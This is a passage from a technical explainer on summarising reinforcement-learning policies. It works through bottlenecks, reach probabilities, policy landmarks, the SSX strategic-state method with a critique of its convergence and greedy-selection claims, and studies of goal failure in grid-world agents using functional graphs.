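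A peak here is a state that scores at least as high as all its neighbours. In a two-room grid, the peaks were the two cells beside the doorway, which scored slightly higher than the doorway itself. If each room has 25 cells, for example, the doorway lies between 25 × 25 pairs of cells in each direction, or 1,250 pairs in all. A cell beside the doorway lies on every path between the 24 other cells of its room and the 26 cells beyond it, or 1,248 pairs counting both directions. It also lies on paths within its own room, such as those along the wall, so its total is higher than the doorway's.

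Plain betweenness depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If b1, b2 and b3 were merged into a single state b, the scores for all pairs would be 5 for J, 4 for b, 3 for B and 2 for A. The b states would rise from last place to second, although the agent would behave as before. With reward weights, B would score 3 and the other three would tie at 2.

For a graph with n states and m arrows, computing every score takes time of order nm + n² log n. It needs memory only of order n + m, so the program doesn't have to store a distance for every pair of states. In a policy graph, steps that are certain to happen have length zero, so B is exactly as far from S as the three b states are. A program that processes B before it has processed all three can miss some of the equally short routes to R2. The method of Luss and colleagues also counts likely paths through a state, but only those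 that leave the state's own cluster.

### States on every route

A **must-pass state** for a region lies on every route to the region that the policy can produce. A state is must-pass if a search from the start can no longer reach the region once that state is deleted from the policy graph. In the nine-state example, J is must-pass for both regions, A only for R1 and B only for R2. None of the b states is must-pass, though a merged state b would be must-pass for R2. The start and the region itself meet the condition trivially.

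This definition does not take into account the probabilities on the arrows. Suppose J led straight to R2 with probability 0.001, taken from b3's share. B would no longer be must-pass for R2, although 99.8% of the episodes that ended there would still go through it. If a trained network gives every action some probability, the policy's must-pass states are the same as the world's. Deleting moves below a probability threshold can help, but it can also cut off a whole region. A threshold of 0.4, for example, would cut off R2. It is safer to report the share of episodes reaching the region that pass through the state, such as the 99.8% for B.

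A very predictable agent has the opposite problem. If it always takes the same twenty steps, every state along the way counts as a bottleneck, so the list of bottlenecks is just the whole route.

### Where the outcome is settled

Lying on the way to a reward is different from affecting which reward the agent gets. To tell the two apart, we need the reach probability of a region from every state, written h(s). For any state s outside the region,

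h(s) = Σ f(s,s′) h(s′), summed over all successors s′

with two boundary values. In the region itself h is 1, and in any state from which the agent can never reach the region h is 0. The equation works because the future depends only on the present state. The chance of success from s is therefore the average of the chances from its successors, weighted by how often the agent moves to each. The zeros have to be set separately. R1 has an arrow to itself, so the equation for R1 only requires that h(R1) = h(R1), which is true of any number.

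For region R2, the values follow by working backwards:

- h(R2) = 1 and h(R1) = 0
- h(B) = 1, so h(b1) = h(b2) = h(b3) = 1
- h(A) = 0
- h(J) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6
- h(S) = 0.6

The equation also works when the graph has loops, where listing every route would never end. Suppose b1 led back to J half the time. Then h(b1) = 0.5 h(J) + 0.5, and h(J) = 0.2 h(b1) + 0.4. Substituting gives 0.9 h(J) = 0.5, so h(J) is about 0.556. For a large graph, a program can start with h at 1 in the region and 0 everywhere else, then apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Unlike the most likely path, h does not depend on pauses or on whether b1, b2 and b3 are merged.

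A **branching state** is one whose possible successors have very different reach probabilities. J is the only one in the example. Its successors have values of 0, 1, 1 and 1 for R2, so the outcome is settled as soon as the agent leaves J. B comes later and is a bottleneck but not a branching state, since it has a single successor and h is already 1 when the agent arrives. An observer who sees the agent at B can predict R2 with certainty, but cannot tell from B why the agent went there rather than to R1.

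The variance of h after the next step measures how much a state branches. At J, where h is 0.6, the variance is 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.24. If every episode eventually ends, the sum over all states of this variance times the expected number of visits per episode is h(S) × (1 − h(S)). This total is also 0.24 here, so J accounts for all the uncertainty about where the agent will end up. Weighting by visits matters because a state may branch sharply but be irrelevant to most episodes if the agent rarely visits it.

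Some agents have no clear branching state. An example is an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells, with a reward at each end, and steps left or right with equal probability. The probability of reaching the right-hand end rises by only 0.1 from one cell to the next. The total uncertainty is 0.25, and each step reduces it by 0.01 on average. The agent visits the middle cell five times per episode on average, so this cell accounts for 0.05, or a fifth of the total, and every other cell accounts for less. The agent has to pass through every cell between the middle and the end it reaches, so these cells are all bottlenecks, but no single cell determines which end that is.

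The agent may not be making a decision at a branching state, because the row for J does not show whether the agent or the environment determines the outcome there.

### Landmarks

When states are detailed, few of them lie on every route. Two game boards that differ only in the position of a distant ghost are different states, so an agent may go through the same door on every run but be in a different state each time. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) describes each state by the facts that are true in it, such as "at the airport" or "has a ticket", and looks for facts that the routes share. A **policy landmark** is a statement about these facts that becomes true at some point in every run of the policy from the start to the goal. A full set of landmarks also records the order in which some of them must come true.

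The running example is a digital assistant that plans a trip from the user's home to a flight. The full policy has many branches for delays and other mishaps, but the summary is a short list of waypoints: go to station 1, the airport shuttle station, the airport, and gate 10, then board the plane. The user can ask about any waypoint, for instance what would happen if they avoided the shuttle station.

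A landmark of the task is a statement that comes true on every possible way of reaching the goal. Each run of a policy is one of those ways, so every landmark of the task is also a landmark of the policy. A policy can also have landmarks that the task lacks. If one policy always uses a taxi, "in a taxi" is a landmark for that policy, but not for the task if other travellers can reach the plane without one. These extra landmarks describe the policy's habits, though the method doesn't require the policy to be a good one.

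Landmarks can also capture routes that share no state. Suppose b1, b2 and b3 are three streets north of a river. None of the streets is must-pass, but "north of the river" and "in b1 or b2 or b3" are both landmarks for R2. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that with enough uses of "or", some set of landmarks covers every state the policy can reach. They do not recommend such a set as a summary, and their method searches only for single facts.

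To find them, the method turns the policy into a classical planning problem, which has a list of initial facts, a goal and actions with known effects. Software already exists for finding facts that every plan for such a problem needs. The translation creates one action for each state that the policy can reach:

- The action is available when all the facts of that state are true.
- It makes true every fact that could result from the policy's choice in that state, even if the facts belong to different random outcomes.
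- It never makes a fact false.

Because facts only accumulate, a planner following any real run of the policy always has at least the facts the agent has at that point, so it can copy the run to the end. The planning problem may also allow plans that match no real run. But a fact that every plan needs as a condition for some action must still appear in every real run, because the real runs are among the plans. This is the core of the soundness theorem, which also covers the order of the landmarks. If the planning problem requires one landmark before another, so does the policy.

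However, the method can miss landmarks. Suppose an agent finds either a key or a card at random, always goes to an office to get the other one, and then opens a vault with both. In the translated problem, the first action supplies both the key and the card, so the planner can open the vault without going to the office. The method therefore misses "in the office", even though it is a landmark of the policy. A second theorem shows that a larger translation, with a separate action for each outcome and facts that can become false again, includes every single-fact landmark. Sreedharan and colleagues used the smaller translation in their experiments because finding every landmark was not their priority.

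The soundness theorem assumes that the world model contains every possible outcome. A model estimated from data may omit a rare outcome that lets the agent bypass a supposed landmark. The guarantee also covers only runs that reach the goal, and the method needs just one such run to exist, so a policy that nearly always fails can still have a list of landmarks. A landmark may also come after the outcome is settled, as "at B" does for R2. If the goal is a reward in either region, "at J" remains a landmark but "at B" does not.

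On four standard planning domains, the policies had more landmarks than the tasks. The difference was clearest in Triangle Tireworld, where the policies could reach an average of 3,973 states. The method found an average of 6.25 landmarks per policy, not counting facts from the start or the goal, and none for the tasks. In the other three domains, the averages ranged from 1.8 to 8.8 for the policies and from 0.8 to 5.2 for the tasks. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that policies have more landmarks as the world becomes more predictable, until the policy follows a single fixed route and every state on it is a landmark. For nearly deterministic tasks, they suggest showing the task's landmarks first, and the policy's only if the user needs more detail.

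## How the SSX method selects strategic states

Strategic State eXplanation (SSX) combines likely paths and bottlenecks. Luss and colleagues first group the states into **meta-states**, clusters of states that the policy connects by likely paths. They then pick a few **strategic states** in each cluster that lie on many of the most likely paths out of it. In a building with four rooms, the clusters would ideally be the rooms and the strategic states would be the doors. Someone who sees a cluster with its strategic state highlighted can read that state as the agent's intermediate goal.

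Luss and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2022 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Find the most likely path between every pair of states.
2. Give each state a position, so that states with likely paths between them are close together.
3. Group the states by position, with a bonus for states that lie on many paths out of their cluster.
4. Choose strategic states in each cluster one at a time, with a penalty for choosing states that are close to each other.

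### A table of path likelihoods

The first step produces a table Γ with one value, γ(s,s′), for each ordered pair of states. Luss and colleagues give each arrow the weight −log f and call γ the "value" of the most likely path. This could mean either the path's total weight or its likelihood, which are 0.916 and 0.4 for the path from J to A in the nine-state example. The choice matters because a path between distant states has a large weight but a small likelihood.

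The rest of the method makes sense only if γ is the likelihood, because the second step needs a number that is large for closely connected states and the fourth step subtracts γ to keep the chosen states apart. Dijkstra's algorithm returns the total weight w, so a program has to convert it to e⁻ʷ. In the nine-state example, γ(S,J) is 1 and γ(S,R2) is 0.2. If the agent never gets from one state to the other, as with A and B, γ is 0.

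### From likelihoods to positions

The second step comes from spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a graph into well-connected parts. It starts from a table called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one state's links, and every other entry is minus the strength of the link between two states. An eigenvector of this table assigns one number to each state. The most useful eigenvector is the one with the smallest eigenvalue above zero. Among all assignments with mean zero and a fixed overall size, it minimises

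Σ (link strength) × (difference between the two states' numbers)², over all pairs of states

Strongly linked states therefore get similar numbers. SSX uses k eigenvectors for k clusters, so each state has k coordinates.

Luss and colleagues compute the eigenvectors with a routine for symmetric tables, but γ depends on direction. They do not explain how they made the table symmetric. One natural choice is to use the larger of γ(s,s′) and γ(s′,s) as the link strength. With that choice, the eigenvector for the nine-state example puts the states at these positions, before scaling:

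- A and R1: 4
- S and J: 1
- b1, b2, b3, B and R2: −2

The three groups are the states before the branch, the states on one side of it, and the states on the other. The agent never moves between b1, b2 and b3, but they share a position because they have the same links to the other states.

Luss and colleagues describe the Laplacian as typically very sparse, which makes its eigenvectors quick to compute. But it is sparse only when many pairs of states have no path between them. If a trained network gives every action some probability and the agent can always turn back, every entry of Γ is above zero. Many entries may be tiny, but a program would have to round them to zero to save time.

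### Counting the paths out of a cluster

The third and fourth steps both use the out-path count of a state s for a cluster Φ:

C(s,Φ) = number of pairs (s′,s″) whose most likely path passes through s, where s′ is in Φ but is not s, and s″ is outside Φ

For the cluster {S, J}, J scores 7 because the paths from S to all seven states outside the cluster pass through it. S scores 0 because no path from J passes through S. For the cluster {b1, b2, b3, B}, B scores 3 because the paths from the three b states to R2 pass through it, and each b state scores 0. These results are reasonable, since the agent leaves the first cluster through J and the second through B.

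However, the scores depend on where the clusters end. The positions above put R2 in the same cluster as B, {b1, b2, b3, B, R2}. No path leaves this cluster, so every state in it, including B, scores 0. If one cluster instead contained everything except R1 and R2, B would score 5 and A and J would score 2 each, as they did when betweenness counted only the paths that end in a reward. J would fall from 7 to 2, below B, even though the agent had not changed.

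Ties between shortest paths also affect the count, because SSX stores only one path per pair. In the large cluster, b1 would score 2, while b2 and b3 would score 0.

The count gives a path of probability 0.001 the same weight as a certain one. Luss and colleagues mention an alternative that replaces the yes-or-no test in C (is s on this path?) with γ(s′,s″). Taken literally, the formula would then no longer depend on whether any path passes through s. They presumably meant to multiply the test by γ. With that change, J would score 1.8 for the cluster {S, J}, the sum of the seven likelihoods.

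### Which cluster a state joins

SSX looks for the clusters that minimise

Σ [(x(s) − c(Φ))² − η C(s,Φ)], over all clusters Φ and all states s in Φ

Here x(s) is the position of s and c(Φ) is the cluster's centre, the average position of its members. The first term alone is the objective of k-means, a common clustering method. The second term is meant for states such as doors, which link the rooms on either side. If many paths that start in one room leave through a door, the door gets a bonus for belonging to that room.

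The constant η sets the size of the bonus. Luss and colleagues report that as η approaches zero, the clusters tend towards equal sizes with unlikely moves between them, while a larger η tends to produce a few large clusters. They found the method stable for η between 0 and 5. This range is hard to interpret because the two terms are on different scales. Eigenvectors usually have length 1, which makes the squared distance between {S, J} and either of the other two groups 1/6, while the counts are whole numbers that grow with the graph. The list of experimental settings does not include η.

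The SSX paper chose the number of clusters by "cross-validation to satisfy human understanding", which seems to mean that people looked at several results and kept the one that was easiest to understand. The appendix also suggests using knowledge of the task or stopping when extra clusters barely improve the objective. Choosing clusters that people can understand is sensible for an explanation, but tidy clusters are then partly the result of human selection, which makes them weaker evidence about the policy.

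The algorithm starts with random clusters. In each round, it assigns every state to the cluster that gives it the lowest score, using the current centres and counts, then recomputes the centres. It stops when the objective changes by less than a set amount. Luss and colleagues state as a proposition that this procedure converges, because the objective is bounded and falls in every round.

In k-means the objective does fall in every round, since moving a state changes nothing for the others until the centres are updated, and updating the centres can only help. In SSX, moving one state can change the out-path counts of all the others. The nine-state example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that η is 1 and that the algorithm has already found the clusters {S, J}, {A, R1} and {b1, b2, b3, B, R2}. Every state is at the centre of its cluster and only J has a count above zero, so the objective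 is −7. The next round goes as follows:

- A scores 0 if it stays. It lies on four paths out of {S, J}, those from S and J to A and to R1, so it would score 1/6 − 4 by joining that cluster.
- The other six states outside {S, J} also lie on at least two paths out of it, so they would score 1/6 − 2 or less by joining.
- All seven therefore join {S, J} at once. No path now leaves the cluster, so all the counts drop to zero.
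- The objective is now just the squared distances from the common centre, which add up to 1.

The objective has risen from −7 to 1, and only one cluster remains. This calculation counts the end of a path as lying on the path, which seems to match the definition. If endpoints don't count, the clusters don't collapse in this example, but the proof still has a gap because the counts still change as states move.

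The clusters in the experiments did not collapse like this. In a four-room grid they matched the rooms almost perfectly, so the software may scale the two terms differently. A safer algorithm would move one state at a time, and only if the move lowers the recomputed objective. It would always stop, because there are finitely many ways to divide the states into clusters. But it would take longer, and its result could still depend on the random start.

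### Choosing the strategic states

Within a cluster Φ, SSX chooses strategic states g₁, …, gₘ to maximise

Σ C(gᵢ,Φ) − λ Σ max(γ(gᵢ,gⱼ), γ(gⱼ,gᵢ))

The first sum, over the chosen states, is larger when those states lie on many paths out of the cluster. The second, over all pairs of chosen states, subtracts a penalty for each pair with a likely path between them in either direction, which spreads the choices out. λ sets the size of the penalty. If γ were the path's weight, the penalty would be largest for distant pairs, so the method would favor states close together. In the nine-state example, the penalty would be infinite for every pair, because the agent can never return to a state it has left.

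SSX uses a greedy algorithm, which adds the state that improves the objective most in each round, rather than comparing all possible sets. The table shows how much each candidate would add to the objective in each round for the cluster that contains everything except R1 and R2, with λ = 1. It leaves out b2 and b3, which never improve the objective.

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2, after B | Round 3, after B and A | Round 4, after B, A and J |
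|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | | | |
| A | 2 | 2 | | |
| J | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | |
| b1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| S | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

SSX selects B first. A and J have equal counts, but J is penalized because its most likely path to B has probability 0.2, while no path leads from A to B. SSX therefore selects A second and J third. The penalty works well here, since the first two states lead to different rewards. If λ were 5, adding J in the third round would lower the objective by 1, so the explanation would omit J, the branching state.

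Luss and colleagues chose the number of strategic states so that each additional state raised the objective by at least 10%. In the table, A adds 40% to the total, J adds 20% and b1 would add 9.5%, so the selected states are B, A and J. The printed algorithm instead stops when the objective rises or falls by less than a threshold, which was 0.1 in all the experiments. Unlike the 10% rule, this lets the algorithm continue after a large fall in the objective, and in this example it would go on to select all seven states in the cluster.

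The value of λ ranged from 0.1 for the small Pac-Man and Pong to 50 for the four-room grid. This may be partly because C grows with the number of states in the graph, while γ is never above 1. A value of λ that spreads out the choices in one graph can therefore have almost no effect in a larger one.

The appendix gives a second definition, in which a strategic state is the last state on a path before the path leaves the cluster. In the example, A and B meet this definition but J does not, whatever the value of λ.

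### How good the greedy choice is

The abstract of the paper says that the objective's mathematical form leads to "efficient high quality greedy selection". The form in question is submodularity, or diminishing returns. An objective is submodular if adding a given state to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the larger one. Luss and colleagues prove this correctly for SSX. A new state w adds

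C(w,Φ) − λ Σ max(γ(w,u), γ(u,w)), over all states u already chosen

Each state already chosen can only increase the penalty, so w adds less as the set grows. In the table, for example, J would add 2, then 1.8, then 1.4.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for some submodular objectives with a limit on the number of choices. This guarantee, which Luss and colleagues do not cite, doesn't apply to SSX because it requires the objective to be monotone, meaning that an extra state never lowers it. In the cluster {S, J}, J alone has the value 7, and adding S changes it to 7 − λ, which is −43 when λ is 50, as in the four-room grid. Theorems for submodular objectives that can fall offer weaker guarantees, but they generally require that the value never be negative, so they don't apply either.

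Greedy selection can fall below 63% on a small policy graph. Suppose the agent starts in a state that leads to a hall, and from the hall it goes to one of four doors with equal probability. Each door leads to a different state outside the cluster. The hall scores 4, for the paths from the start to the four outside states. Each door scores 2, for the paths from the start and from the hall. The greedy algorithm takes the hall first. With λ at 50, adding a door then contributes 2 − 50 × 0.25 = −10.5, so a program that stops when no addition raises the total ends with 4. The four doors together total 8, twice as much, with no penalty because the agent never goes from one door to another.

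A better optimiser would not necessarily give a better explanation. The agent's route is decided in the hall, and the agent leaves the cluster through the doors. The doors score higher under the objective only because paths from two states count towards each door, while paths from only one state count towards the hall. For clusters of moderate size, a researcher could also compare the greedy choice with many other sets to check whether it is close to the best.

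### Where the rewards come in

Neither the clustering objective nor the selection objective includes reward. Reward affects the result indirectly, because the policy was trained to maximize it. The preprint describes the aim as choosing states that "go to different highly rewarding parts of the state space", but the conference version's wording, states that "explore different meta-states consistent with the expert policy", is closer to the formulas.

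SSX also requires somebody to name a goal state. In the cluster that contains the goal, SSX makes the goal the only strategic state. The algorithm allows for one goal, but the nine-state example has two rewards. If R1 is the goal, SSX treats the cluster {b1, b2, b3, B, R2} like any other. No path leaves that cluster, so all its states score 0 and SSX has no basis for choosing among them, even though the agent ends 60% of its episodes there.

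Even when SSX picks useful states, such as B and A in the table, its output does not show which reward each one leads to. Adding each state's reach probabilities to the explanation would show this, and would also distinguish J, where both outcomes are still possible, from A and B, where the outcome is already certain.

### Strategic states and bottlenecks

Luss and colleagues distinguish strategic states from bottlenecks, which they describe as independent of any policy. The method identifies strategic states from the paths of the policy being explained and needs no separate map of the environment.

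The contrast holds for betweenness on a world graph, but not for all the earlier work. Menache, Mannor and Shimkin had a learning agent build the map from its own history, so their bottlenecks depended on the agent's behavior. Betweenness on a policy graph also depends on the policy, and the out-path count is a version of betweenness restricted to paths that start in one cluster and end outside it. The main difference is in the graph and the choice of start and end states.

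IBM, the employer of all three researchers, filed a patent application for the method in June 2022. One of its claims uses the older word, covering "bottleneck states" that lead to different highly rewarding parts of the state space, according to the patent office's decision, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Understanding Reinforcement Learning Policies by Identifying Strategic States*.

### Work since 2023

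In November 2025, the examiner rejected all 20 claims of that application as an abstract idea and as obvious in light of earlier work. The examiner argued in part that a person could compute the paths and pick out the states in their head or with pen and paper. Prosecution Insights lists a further response from IBM in May 2026. This legal judgment has little bearing on whether the method explains agents well.

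CAPS (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) groups states with a decision tree and summarises the policy as a directed graph of the groups, with descriptions in ordinary language. It shows the reader this graph, whereas SSX shows clusters and selected states.

*StateMask* (Cheng, 2023) looks for the states that matter most to the agent's final reward. It trains a second network to make the agent act at random at some steps without changing its performance. The critical steps are those where acting at random would reduce performance. The states found this way can be very different from those SSX selects. For example, if the only moves available at J lead to A and the three b states, an agent choosing at random there would still collect the same reward, so J would not count as critical even though the choice made there determines where the agent goes.

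## Experiments in which every state can be listed

In a small enough world, a program can check what the agent does in every state and draw the complete policy graph, so missing data can't be the reason for a poor explanation.

### Four rooms and their doors

Luss and colleagues tried SSX on such a world, a standard test called Four Rooms. Walls divide an 11 × 11 grid into four rooms connected by doorways, and the goal is in the upper right corner. The state is just the agent's position. The policy came from value iteration, an algorithm that guesses the return the agent can expect from each cell, then repeatedly improves the guesses until they stop changing much. On a grid this small, it finds the best policy.

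SSX divided the cells into four clusters that match the rooms "exactly" according to the figure's caption, but almost perfectly according to the main text. In each room except the goal's, it chose the two doors as strategic states. In the two rooms next to the goal's room, it chose the door to the goal's room first.

The ranking of the doors is more informative than the clusters. A method that used only the positions of the walls could also find the rooms and doors, so a match between clusters and rooms can't show that the clusters reflect the policy. The ranking does depend on the policy, since a random walk would favour neither door much. A stronger test would be to move the goal, or train an agent that avoids one of the rooms, and check whether the clusters and doors change.

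It is less clear why SSX chose the second door. From a room next to the goal room, the best route never goes back through the other door. If the policy and the grid were deterministic, no path out of the room would pass through that door, and its out-path count would be zero. Randomness in the policy or the grid probably made backward moves possible but unlikely. Since the out-path count doesn't depend on how likely each path is, the second door may be on a route that the agent almost never takes.

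### Grouping cells by action

Luss and colleagues compared their clusters with two other ways of grouping the cells. The first was VIPER, a method that *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced for turning a neural network's policy into a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with an action at the end of each branch. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a policy is safe, and existing software can check a tree much more easily than it can check a network.

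VIPER runs the network, records the states it meets, and trains a tree to choose the same actions. It then runs the tree, asks the network what it would have done in the states the tree reached, adds these answers to the record and trains a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the best one. When it draws training examples from the record, it gives each state the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), taking the minimum over all actions a

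Here V(s) is the network's expected return from s, and Q(s,a) is its expected return if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action in s. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and got perfect scores at balancing a pole on a cart and at Pong, where they were given coordinates instead of pixels. In a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, the checking software found a starting position from which the tree would lose. After making the paddle slightly longer, Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree never loses.

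This weighting is better suited to verification than to explaining routes. If J in the nine-state example offers four actions, it has weight zero for the same reason that StateMask would not count it as critical, so it never appears in the training set. The tree could then always go to A, or never go there, and still earn as much as the original agent.

On Four Rooms, VIPER's groups are the cells where the agent moves up, down, left or right. Luss and colleagues found these groups scattered and hard to describe. In the lower left room, for example, cells where the agent moves up split the group where it moves right. Some of this scatter may come from arbitrary choices in the policy rather than from VIPER. The goal is above and to the right of that room, so moving up and moving right are equally good in many of its cells. Breaking these ties consistently might have produced neater groups.

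The second comparison was a grouping made for compression. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, looked for a small number of groups that would still let a learner act like an expert. Their method minimises

H + β × (average difference between the expert's action probabilities in a cell and those of the cell's group)

H is the entropy of the groups, which is low when a few groups cover most of the expert's visits. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A larger β makes imitation matter more and typically leads to more groups. The method produced four groups with β at 1, including one for moving up and one for moving right, and nine with β at 20. Two groups performed nearly as well as the expert, while a single group lost about 0.45 in value. *A Theory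 of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such groupings lossy because they give up some of the expert's performance for a smaller description.

Luss and colleagues reproduced the picture with four groups, which are also scattered. In the original experiment, the agent slipped sideways on 10% of moves and the expert acted at random 5% of the time, so the picture may describe a different policy from the one for SSX. They also acknowledge that groups made for compression don't need to be readable.

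The comparison illustrates the groupings with three pictures of one small grid, but doesn't measure how well each grouping describes the agent or how easily people understand it. Rooms are easier to name than scattered patches, but the patches, unlike the rooms, show which way the agent moves from each cell.

### One successor for every state

If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, and that action always leads to the same next state, then f(s,s′) is 1 for one state s′ and 0 for all others. Each state therefore has exactly one arrow leading out of it. Mathematicians call this a **functional graph** because the next state is a function of the current one.

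Because such a graph is finite, following its arrows from any state eventually leads back to a state already visited, and the same steps then repeat forever. Every state therefore leads to exactly one end, which is either a loop or a single state with an arrow to itself. The states that lead to the same end form its **basin**, so every state belongs to exactly one basin.

In the nine-state example, suppose again that J offers four actions and that the probabilities in its row are the agent's own. A greedy agent, which always takes its most probable action, goes from J to A every time. The graph then has two basins, {S, J, A, R1} and {b1, b2, b3, B, R2}. Every episode starts in S, so the greedy agent always ends in R1. If the same agent instead draws its actions at random according to its probabilities, it ends in R2 60% of the time. The basin of R2 is the larger one, with five of the nine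 states, but a basin's share of the states equals the greedy agent's share of episodes ending there only if every state is equally likely to be the start.

If the randomness at J comes from the environment instead, acting greedily does not remove it. The agent still ends in R2 60% of the time, and its graph is not functional.

Most of the measures in the previous sections become trivial in a functional graph. A most likely path has probability 1 or does not exist, so the logarithmic distance is zero or infinite. Reach probabilities are all 0 or 1, so there are no branching states, and every state between the start and the reward is a must-pass state. Knowing which basin each state belongs to is still useful, but it adds little when the agent always succeeds. For example, in a deterministic version of Four Rooms, the best policy would put the whole grid in one basin.

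Basins are more useful when an agent fails. If a greedy agent moves from one cell to another and then back, it repeats that loop forever, whereas an agent with a little randomness would eventually leave.

### Agents that must reach any goal

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) used functional graphs to study this kind of failure. A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal at the start of each episode and has to learn to reach any goal from anywhere. Dash's agents moved up, down, left or right on a grid and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. A small network estimated the value V(s,g) of being in cell s when the goal is g. The greedy agent moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest value, so each goal had its own functional graph, and Dash computed all of them.

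The main experiment used an open 8 × 8 grid and temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each cell's value towards that of the next cell. There were four variations:

- training with goals on the edge of the grid more often
- training by the Monte Carlo method, which uses the actual return of each episode
- an open 12 × 12 grid
- an 8 × 8 grid with walls and a narrow passage

In each of the five settings, Dash trained 20 agents for 500 episodes each, varying only the random seed. He then tested every agent on every pair of start and goal, with a limit of 16 steps on the open 8 × 8 grid and 24 on the other two grids.

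In the main experiment, the agents reached the goal from an average of 44% of starts, ranging from 26% for the worst seed to 67% for the best. The worst agent had done better in training, where it reached the goal in 49% of its last 100 episodes while still taking occasional random actions. Those actions may have freed it from loops, though its network was also still changing and the training episodes covered only a sample of the pairs. Another agent did better in the test, where it acted greedily and reached the goal from 59% of starts, than in its last 100 training episodes, where it reached the goal in 31%.

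### Pointing into the goal

Dash's main measure is **local goal support**, the fraction of cells next to the goal from which the greedy agent moves into the goal. A goal away from the grid's edges has four neighbours, so its support can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A goal in a corner has two neighbours, and a goal elsewhere on an edge has three.

If the support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell. It moves one cell at a time, so it can enter the goal only from a neighbouring cell, and zero support means that no neighbour points to the goal. Being next to the goal is therefore a landmark for every policy that reaches the goal from elsewhere in the grid.

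Conversely, if the support is above zero, at least one neighbour is a successful start. But full support doesn't guarantee success from farther away, because paths from distant cells may enter a loop that never comes near the goal.

Dash counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than 25% of starts, and predicted failure wherever the support was 0.5 or less. In the main experiment, 92.1% of the goals he flagged were failures (the precision), and he flagged 92.9% of all failures (the recall). The figures in the paper imply that about 52% of the goals were failures, so flagging every goal would have had a precision of about 52%. On the 12 × 12 grid the precision was 93.9%, but about 78% of the goals there were failures, so the improvement over flagging every goal was smaller.

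### How much of the prediction is built in

The definition of support partly explains these results, because the goal's neighbours are also starting cells, and each one that points to the goal is a successful start. This overlap is small. On the open 8 × 8 grid, four neighbours are only 4 of the 63 possible starts, and a goal counts as a failure if it has fewer than 16 successful starts.

Every successful route has to enter the goal through a neighbour that points to it, so the agent is certain to fail if no neighbour does. A single such neighbour could be enough for the agent to succeed from all 63 starts, since every route could pass through that cell. The proof therefore justifies predicting failure only when no neighbour points to the goal. At this threshold of zero, the precision was 1.000, as it had to be, but the recall was only 0.171. For all the other failures, the link between weak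 support and failure was observed in these particular networks and does not follow from the proof.

The finding may also depend on how the agents choose their moves. As Dash describes the training, each update changes the value of the cell that the agent is leaving. Episodes end at the goal, so the goal's value is never updated, and the network has to extrapolate it from the surrounding cells. An agent next to the goal uses this extrapolated value to decide whether to step in. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cells two steps from the goal should have a value of about 0.99, so a small error in the extrapolation can send the agent past the goal.

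A common alternative is to add the reward for a move to the discounted value of the next cell. An agent next to the goal would then value stepping in at 1 and any other move at about 0.99 at most, if its other values were roughly right, so it would usually step in. Most goals would have full support, so the measure would predict very little, and the proof would still hold but seldom apply.

### Where the other routes end

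To describe what happens farther from the goal, Dash sorted all 7,760 graphs from the five settings into four types:

- **Competitor-dominated** (54.1%): the basin of one loop or stuck cell contains at least half of the grid and is larger than the goal's basin. The mean success rate was 0.073.
- **Fragmented** (24.5%): several basins share the grid, with none large enough for the graph to be competitor-dominated or goal-dominant. Two cells picked at random have at least a 30% chance of being in different basins. The mean success rate was 0.244.
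- **Goal-dominant** (17.4%): the goal's basin contains at least 75% of the grid. The mean success rate was 0.944.
- **Partial or contested** (4.0%): all the other graphs. The mean success rate was 0.554.

The differences in success follow almost directly from the definitions, because the goal's basin is the set of cells from which the agent eventually reaches it. The average basin size and the average success rate are nearly equal, so few agents ran out of time on the way to the goal. The types still help distinguish failures. One network reached the cell (3,4) from every start, but when the goal was (4,3), diagonally next to it, the network got stuck in a loop in the upper part of the grid from most starts.

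The shares vary a lot between settings, as this table of percentages shows.

| Setting | Competitor-dominated | Fragmented | Goal-dominant | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, main experiment | 50.8 | 9.4 | 34.1 | 5.8 |
| 8 × 8, more edge goals | 54.8 | 4.5 | 35.2 | 5.5 |
| 8 × 8, Monte Carlo | 46.4 | 42.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 12 × 12 | 64.9 | 23.4 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 × 8, narrow passage | 36.7 | 49.3 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

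The overall figure of 54.1% depends on this mixture. The 12 × 12 grid accounts for 37% of the graphs because it has more cells and therefore more goals.

The grid with the narrow passage is the most similar of these to the bottlenecks in the earlier sections. The rule for predicting failure worked about as well there, with a precision of 0.924 and a recall of 0.872. But goals with full support had a mean success rate of only 0.632, compared with 0.915 in the main experiment. The agents that failed to reach these goals ended up in different places, and some kept walking into a wall. On average, 36% of cells lay outside the goal's basin, and the largest other basin held only 17%.

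Local goal support covers only the cells around the goal, so it can't detect a failure at the passage. But the same proof would work there. If the passage is the only way between two parts of the grid, and the agent never moves through it towards the goal, every start on the far side fails. Checking the arrows in the passage would take as little computation as checking those around the goal, but Dash's measures do not treat them separately.

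### Small worlds and short training

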